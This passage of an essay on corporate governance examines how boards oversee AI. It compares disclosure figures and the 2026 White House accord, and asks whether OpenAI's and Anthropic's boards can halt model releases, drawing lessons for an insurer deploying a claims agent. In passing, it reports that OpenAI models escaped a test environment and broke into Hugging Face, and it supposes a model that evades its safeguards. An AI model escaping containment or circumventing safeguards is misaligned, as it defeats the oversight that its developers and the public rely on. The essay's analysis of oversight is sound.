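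Shareholders can also put a proposal to a vote. The Conference Board's *Proxy Season Review 2026* (2026) counted 24 AI proposals in 2026, up from 18 in 2025, even though the total number of shareholder proposals fell by 20%. The AI proposals that did best concerned practical effects, such as energy use, water demand and data governance. Broad requests about AI governance frameworks did less well, which is somewhat at odds with the surveys, in which investors strongly favoured disclosure of governance.

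Investors may have a good reason for the difference. A report on electricity use gives them a figure to compare with last year's, while a report on a governance framework may only repeat general terms such as "oversees" and "reviews". They may also prefer to raise governance in private meetings. Broader requests have sometimes drawn substantial support. According to ISS-Corporate, the first AI proposal at Apple received nearly 40% of votes in early 2024. At companies such as Meta, where some shares carry extra votes, the totals can hide how much support a proposal had among other shareholders.

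The demand for disclosure may encourage empty wording. Investors told Henderson and Smith that they now use AI tools to read filings and compare companies. If these tools only check whether a committee's duties include the words "artificial intelligence", a company can pass the check by adding that phrase to the committee's charter.

### An early stage of oversight or a new label

These disclosures have two plausible readings. The more hopeful one is that boards are in the early stages of real oversight and will disclose more detail as they work out what to do. ISS-Corporate takes roughly this view when it describes the implementation of AI governance as "at an early stage". The other reading is that companies now describe their committees as overseeing AI, although those committees work exactly as before.

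Cybersecurity offers a useful comparison, because boards took responsibility for it earlier. The table uses EY's figures for Fortune 100 companies.

| What the company disclosed | Cyber, 2019 | Cyber, 2023 | Cyber, 2025 | AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A committee responsible for the subject | 81% | 92% | 96% | 40% |
| Anything about how management reports to the board | 57% | 84% | 100% | 16% |
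| Which executive reports | 27% | 56% | 89% | 8% |
| How often management reports, even if only "regularly" | 44% | 77% | 99% | 9% |

The AI column gives some support to the view that naming a committee may be only a label. In 2025, about 32 of the 80 companies named a committee for AI, but only about 13 disclosed anything about how management reports to the board. So at least 19 companies named a committee without describing that reporting to investors.

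The cybersecurity columns show that disclosure of reporting went from patchy to universal in six years. This seems to support the early-stage reading, but new rules may also explain the rise. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission began requiring companies to describe the board's oversight of cyber risk, management's role in handling it, and whether they use outside assessors or consultants. The share of companies disclosing an outside adviser on cybersecurity then rose from 43% in 2023 to 99% in 2025. Since these are among America's largest companies, most of those that disclosed no adviser in 2023 probably had one already and started mentioning it because they had to.

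This is a reason to doubt any inference from a company's silence, including its silence about AI. It also means a new rule could push every figure in the AI column close to 100% without changing what any board does. Disclosure of cyber oversight is already nearly universal, yet Lowry and colleagues found in interviews that much of what directors without expertise do about it is symbolic.

Glass Lewis's figures provide another rough check on whether disclosed oversight usually means active oversight. If it does, companies that disclose oversight should be much more likely to have a published AI policy. Among the S&P 100, 54% disclosed oversight, 45% had a policy and 28% had both. Companies that disclosed oversight were therefore only somewhat more likely to have a policy than those that didn't (52% compared with 37%).

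Each reading is probably true of some companies, but we can't tell from the counts how many. The jump from 11% to 40% in one year fits either reading, because a board can make a committee responsible for AI with one vote and may then spend several years learning to oversee it, or never start.

### Disclosures that would tell them apart

A disclosure helps investors distinguish companies with real oversight of AI from the rest only if one group is more likely to publish it. Suppose half of all companies have real oversight, and 90% of these and 70% of the rest would write that a committee oversees AI. An investor who reads that sentence should raise their estimate of the chance that the company has real oversight only from 50% to 56%. Now suppose 30% of the companies with real oversight, and 3% of the others, would publish how many AI proposals the committee sent back. An investor who finds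 that number should raise their estimate from 50% to 91%. If the company doesn't publish it, the estimate should fall only from 50% to 42%, because most companies with real oversight don't publish it either.

The insurer could include a paragraph like this one in its proxy statement:

> In 2027, management brought the audit committee five proposals for AI agents that can move money. The committee approved two, approved a third with a lower payment cap, and returned the other two for further testing. Management reported four serious faults to the committee, taking as long as 19 days after staff discovered them. Outside loss adjusters inspected 800 paid claims they had chosen at random and found 11 that the agent should not have paid.

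It is shorter than many existing descriptions of AI oversight, and a lay investor can understand all of it. The first two sentences show that the committee makes decisions and doesn't approve every proposal. Investors can compare the 19 days with next year's figure. The inspections are the best evidence about the agent itself, since a committee can return proposals for bad reasons as well as good ones.

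Precise statements are also riskier to fake than vague ones. A company that falsely claims to have sent back two proposals can face legal action for misleading its shareholders, and its minutes would contradict the claim. A claim that a committee "oversaw" AI would be very hard to disprove.

The insurer's lawyers would probably object to the paragraph, because shareholders could quote the 19 days in a lawsuit. They might also worry about helping criminals. That worry is a fair reason to leave out the exact payment cap, because dishonest garages could use it to decide how large a false claim to submit, but it doesn't apply to the number of proposals the committee returned. The company could also withhold details of a fault until fixing it.

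If investors treated two returned proposals as a sign of a good board, the head of claims could submit two hopeless ones each year for the committee to return. Disclosing a brief reason for each decision would make this harder, and so would disclosing what changed in a returned proposal before the committee approved it. Inspection results would be harder still to manipulate, provided the loss adjusters continue to choose the claims and the company publishes the result every year, good or bad.

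## Whether boards of frontier AI companies can stop a release

The insurer's claims agent probably runs on a model from one of the frontier AI companies, the few that build the most capable models. Someone at that company decided to release the model before the insurer's directors heard of the agent. Some frontier companies have written down their boards' powers over these decisions in more detail than companies usually do. Their directors also face stronger pressure to approve, because a rival may release first, investors have committed enormous sums, and the engineers who want to go ahead are hard to replace.

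### A board committee that receives reports

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino reports that Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures.

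Under the accord, each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. They should cover cybersecurity, biological, and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking into other systems. A separate internal team should check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems. An outside auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. An independent board committee should receive reports from all these people and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

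Mascellino's account of the committee's role mentions no power to halt a release. Suppose an auditor reports on Monday that a model can sometimes get around its safeguards, and the company plans to release it on Thursday. If management promises a fix in the next version, the committee could argue that it did its job by reading the report and obtaining that promise. A committee with the power to halt the release would have to decide whether to let it go ahead on Thursday.

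The accord had no deadlines at first. The companies agreed on some with the White House's AI task force 65 days later, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company should form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

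These dates make it easier to check whether a company has done what it promised. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a committee could hold its January meeting a month after the company hired them, with no findings to discuss. The standards are due on the same day as the meeting, so the committee might be reviewing compliance with rules only a few days old.

### What a voluntary promise is worth

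The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

Londono (2026) is more favourable in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Londono calls the commitment "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves questions unanswered. At the signing, Zuckerberg defended the several layers of auditing and stressed that the public needs confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

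Layers of review can help a good deal if the people in them look for different things. If the internal controls, the checking team and the outside auditor each independently caught half of the faults that reached them, together they would catch 87.5%. The 50% rate is hypothetical, and three groups that relied on the same internal logs would catch fewer faults.

The company also decides where the layers apply. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. If a company left out areas containing 30% of its faults, the same three layers would catch only 61% of all faults. Every report to the board committee would still be accurate, so the committee would see nothing wrong.

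Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed. Before the accord existed, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended that governments accept AI executives' offer to G7 leaders of common standards, but include officials and civil society in writing the standards and make them enforceable. As Desai complained, the accord still doesn't define who may act as an assessor, even though the companies now have less than a month to hire one.

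As critics point out, a company could leave the accord, or comply only on paper, without paying a fine. The accord still has some value, because a company that repeats the promise in a filing to investors can be sued if the statement is false. The signatories have also said that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but a law that copied them exactly would not settle whether the board's committee could stop a release.

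### OpenAI's power to halt

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business and can appoint and remove all of its directors.

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how OpenAI decides whether to release a model. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place then decides whether the model is safe enough. But the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and even halt a release. OpenAI accepted this in a memorandum with California's attorney general.

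The committee may halt a model that meets all of the company's own safety thresholds. This power is valuable because thresholds cover only dangers that somebody anticipated. If testers found that a model passed every test but behaved strangely in ways nobody had planned for, the committee could halt it without proving that it had failed a test. Doing so would take some courage, though, since management could truthfully say that the model had met the agreed standard.

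The committee's power has grown a good deal. It could only make recommendations to the board when OpenAI set it up in May 2024, and Altman was one of its leaders (Carrier Management, 2024), even though it advised on his own projects as chief executive. OpenAI made the committee independent that September, and Altman was no longer a member. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning, so a lack of technical knowledge is not its main problem.

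Money may be a bigger obstacle to stopping a release. The foundation holds 26% of the commercial business, and many of its directors also sit on the business's board. If a delay reduced the company's value by $1 billion, the foundation would lose about $260 million that it could have given to charity, so a director could sincerely believe that a prompt release served the public. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, thinks the arrangement protects the non-profit's role better than earlier proposals, but told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

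OpenAI has tried to reduce this conflict. Kolter serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer. He can't block a decision there, but he can hear about a planned release directly and tell the other foundation directors.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that OpenAI stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group, set measurable thresholds that outsiders can enforce, and commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses one. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI. Taking away the override would give the final decision to employees, who may be no more independent of the company than Altman is. A milder change would send every override to the board's committee,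 with the group's written reasons, before the release. The directors would then spend their limited time on cases where the company's experts disagreed with management.

The power to stop a release can also come too late. The institute urges OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before its staff use a model widely. When OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the harm came from testing, so a veto on selling a model to customers would not have prevented it. At Google DeepMind, the institute found a more basic gap and asked the company to establish clear decision-making authority, appoint an executive risk officer and have an independent audit.

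### Anthropic's majority on the board

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, has been publicly traded since 19 November 2026. It has focused on who chooses its directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three, and the founders can decide those elections because they hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters.

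If a release came to a board vote, the trust's four appointees could stop it even if the other three directors disagreed. If the trustees decide by majority, three people could choose most of the directors of one of the world's most valuable companies. The trustees also have no stake like the OpenAI Foundation's 26%, and lose no money if a model is late.

But management may not have to ask the board before releasing a model. Stokel-Walker found that the company's prospectus, the document it issued to investors before selling them shares, doesn't make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful and possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told him he hadn't seen "any explicit mandate" for deferring to the board on such decisions. Such a rule may appear in an internal policy instead, but management can usually change a policy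 more easily than a company's founding documents.

Without such a rule, the trust can act only slowly, so it is better suited to choosing cautious directors years in advance than to stopping one release. Trustees who heard that a dangerous model was due out in a week could ask the directors they had appointed to intervene. If those directors refused, the trustees would have to find replacements, who would then have to learn enough about the model to act. By then, customers could have been using it for weeks.

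Frazier called the structure "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments" he had seen, but also a gamble on the trustees' character. The founders helped select the first trustees, and may have chosen people who would protect the company's mission, people who would agree with the founders, or some of each. The founders' votes also prevent outside shareholders from forcing them to speed up or slow down a release.

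In a Harvard Journal of Law & Technology article on the governance of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Fan and Nguyen propose changing company law to require AI start-ups to have a board-level AI safety committee. This would make it harder for a company to abolish its committee when it became inconvenient. Anthropic's case suggests that the law should also specify which decisions must go to the committee, because otherwise people can bypass even a well-chosen committee without breaking any rule.

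### What happened when OpenAI's board used its power

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him. OpenAI was then a non-profit that controlled a commercial subsidiary, and no shareholder could vote its directors out.

Helen Toner, one of those directors, said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that the board was not told in advance about the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. She also said that Altman hadn't told the board that he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. This is one side's account of a dispute, but it suggests that the board's formal authority over the whole organisation didn't ensure that it knew about the company's most important product before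 the public did.

Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Other investors also pressed for Altman's return. He was back four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

OpenAI then commissioned an independent review from a law firm. According to Stokel-Walker, the review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. People still dispute exactly what happened. If the review is right, the directors were not trying to stop a dangerous model. The missing information still matters for safety, because directors who don't trust the chief executive can't rely on being told that a model is safe.

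In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board had formal authority and the employees had much of the real authority, though here it came from their ability to leave as well as their knowledge. A company whose main asset is a few hundred scarce researchers can lose most of its value in a weekend if they leave. The directors also gave the public almost no specific reason for the dismissal, so employees had little to weigh against their loyalty to Altman and the money they stood to lose.

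A board could still halt a release in some cases. Postponing a model for a month is a much smaller step than dismissing a popular chief executive, and fewer people would resign over it. Suppose a release has a 10% chance of causing harm of 50 points, for an expected loss of 5. A month's delay to fix the problem means a loss of 2 points, while dismissing the chief executive means a loss of 100. A board that can order the delay gains 3 points by doing so, but a board that can only dismiss the chief executive does better to let the release go ahead. The committee's present power to halt a single release is therefore an improvement on what OpenAI's directors had in practice in 2023.

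A halt would also be easier to defend than the dismissal was. The committee could say that testers had found a specific fault and that the release would proceed once an outside evaluator had confirmed the fix. Employees might disagree, but they would know what the committee wanted and roughly how long the halt would last.

### Whether anyone can see the power in use

Outsiders can't easily learn how often OpenAI's committee intervenes. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because these companies don't have to publish much. In July 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI was delaying an open-weight model, one that anybody can download, to run more safety tests. OpenAI released it the following month. His announcement didn't mention the committee, so the delay could have been the committee's decision or management's alone.

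The committee could also influence a release without voting to halt it. For example, Kolter might say on the phone that the tests for biological risks looked inadequate, and management might quietly delay the release by two weeks. An outsider would see an ordinary schedule change. The company could make this influence visible by publishing how many releases the committee reviewed, how many changes it required and how long those changes took.

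Meta has already experimented with an outside body that publishes its decisions. Its Oversight Board, which is distinct from its board of directors, began hearing cases in 2020. The members, who include lawyers, journalists and former politicians, review Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Meta funds the Oversight Board through a separate trust, so that the company can't easily punish an unwelcome ruling by cutting its budget.

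Meta has promised to follow the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. The board also recommends policy changes, which Meta must answer publicly but may reject. Anyone can count how often the board has overruled Meta and read why, but outsiders have no such record of release decisions at AI companies.

But Meta kept the largest decisions for itself. In January 2025, it announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The Oversight Board criticised Meta that April for making the changes hastily, but had no power to reverse them. An AI company could easily do the same by letting a safety committee rule on small questions, such as which customers may use a risky feature, while executives alone decide when to release the next model. Meta's experience therefore supports publishing a committee's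 decisions, but it also suggests checking which decisions are never referred to the committee.

### What the insurer can copy

An ordinary company that buys an agent can't stop the release of the underlying model, but it can refuse to use the model. That decision is easier in most respects than the one OpenAI's committee faces.

| | Frontier AI company | The insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of waiting a month | A rival may release first | About $180,000, if the agent would replace 30 handlers who each cost $6,000 a month |
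| Who would resist | Scarce researchers, investors and the chief executive | Mainly the head of claims |
| Evidence available | Tests for dangers that may never have occurred | Visits to 200 damaged cars and houses |
| Chance to start small | Limited, once a model is on general release | Good, since the agent can begin with $10,000 a day |
| Chance to reverse the decision | None for a model that people have downloaded | Good, if handlers can take over the claims |

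The pressures that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023 included a threat of mass resignation. The insurer's directors are unlikely to face such a threat if their audit committee wants another month of inspections, so they can't blame the same pressures if they never refuse anything.

The insurer can, like OpenAI, write down who decides and who may stop the decision. Its board could resolve that the risk officer approves the claims agent, that the audit committee may suspend it for any reason, and that the head of claims can't restart it without the committee's consent. The board should also state which proposals must go to the committee, to avoid the gap in Anthropic's prospectus. The committee should be able to suspend the agent without dismissing anyone, because directors will probably leave an agent running if they have to confront the chief executive to stop it.

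Elaborate ownership structures like Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation are much less useful to the insurer. They exist partly because the companies' founders feared that shareholders would want to move too fast with a technology that could harm the whole world. The insurer's shareholders would bear most of the cost of paying false claims, so their interests on fraud are fairly close to the board's. Their interests differ more on wrongly rejected claims, but an insurance regulator already exists to protect customers.

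The insurer's directors also cannot rely on the vendor's safety committee to do their job. Before clearing a model for release, the committee asks whether the model might help somebody build a weapon or break into computer networks. It has no reason to ask whether the model can recognise a doctored repair estimate from a garage, so a model that is safe by the developer's standards could still lose the insurer $5 million.

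If the vendor's committee made the company withdraw a model already in use, the insurer's claims agent might stop working that day or switch to an older model that nobody at the insurer had tested. The insurer's directors should ask what the contract says about this.
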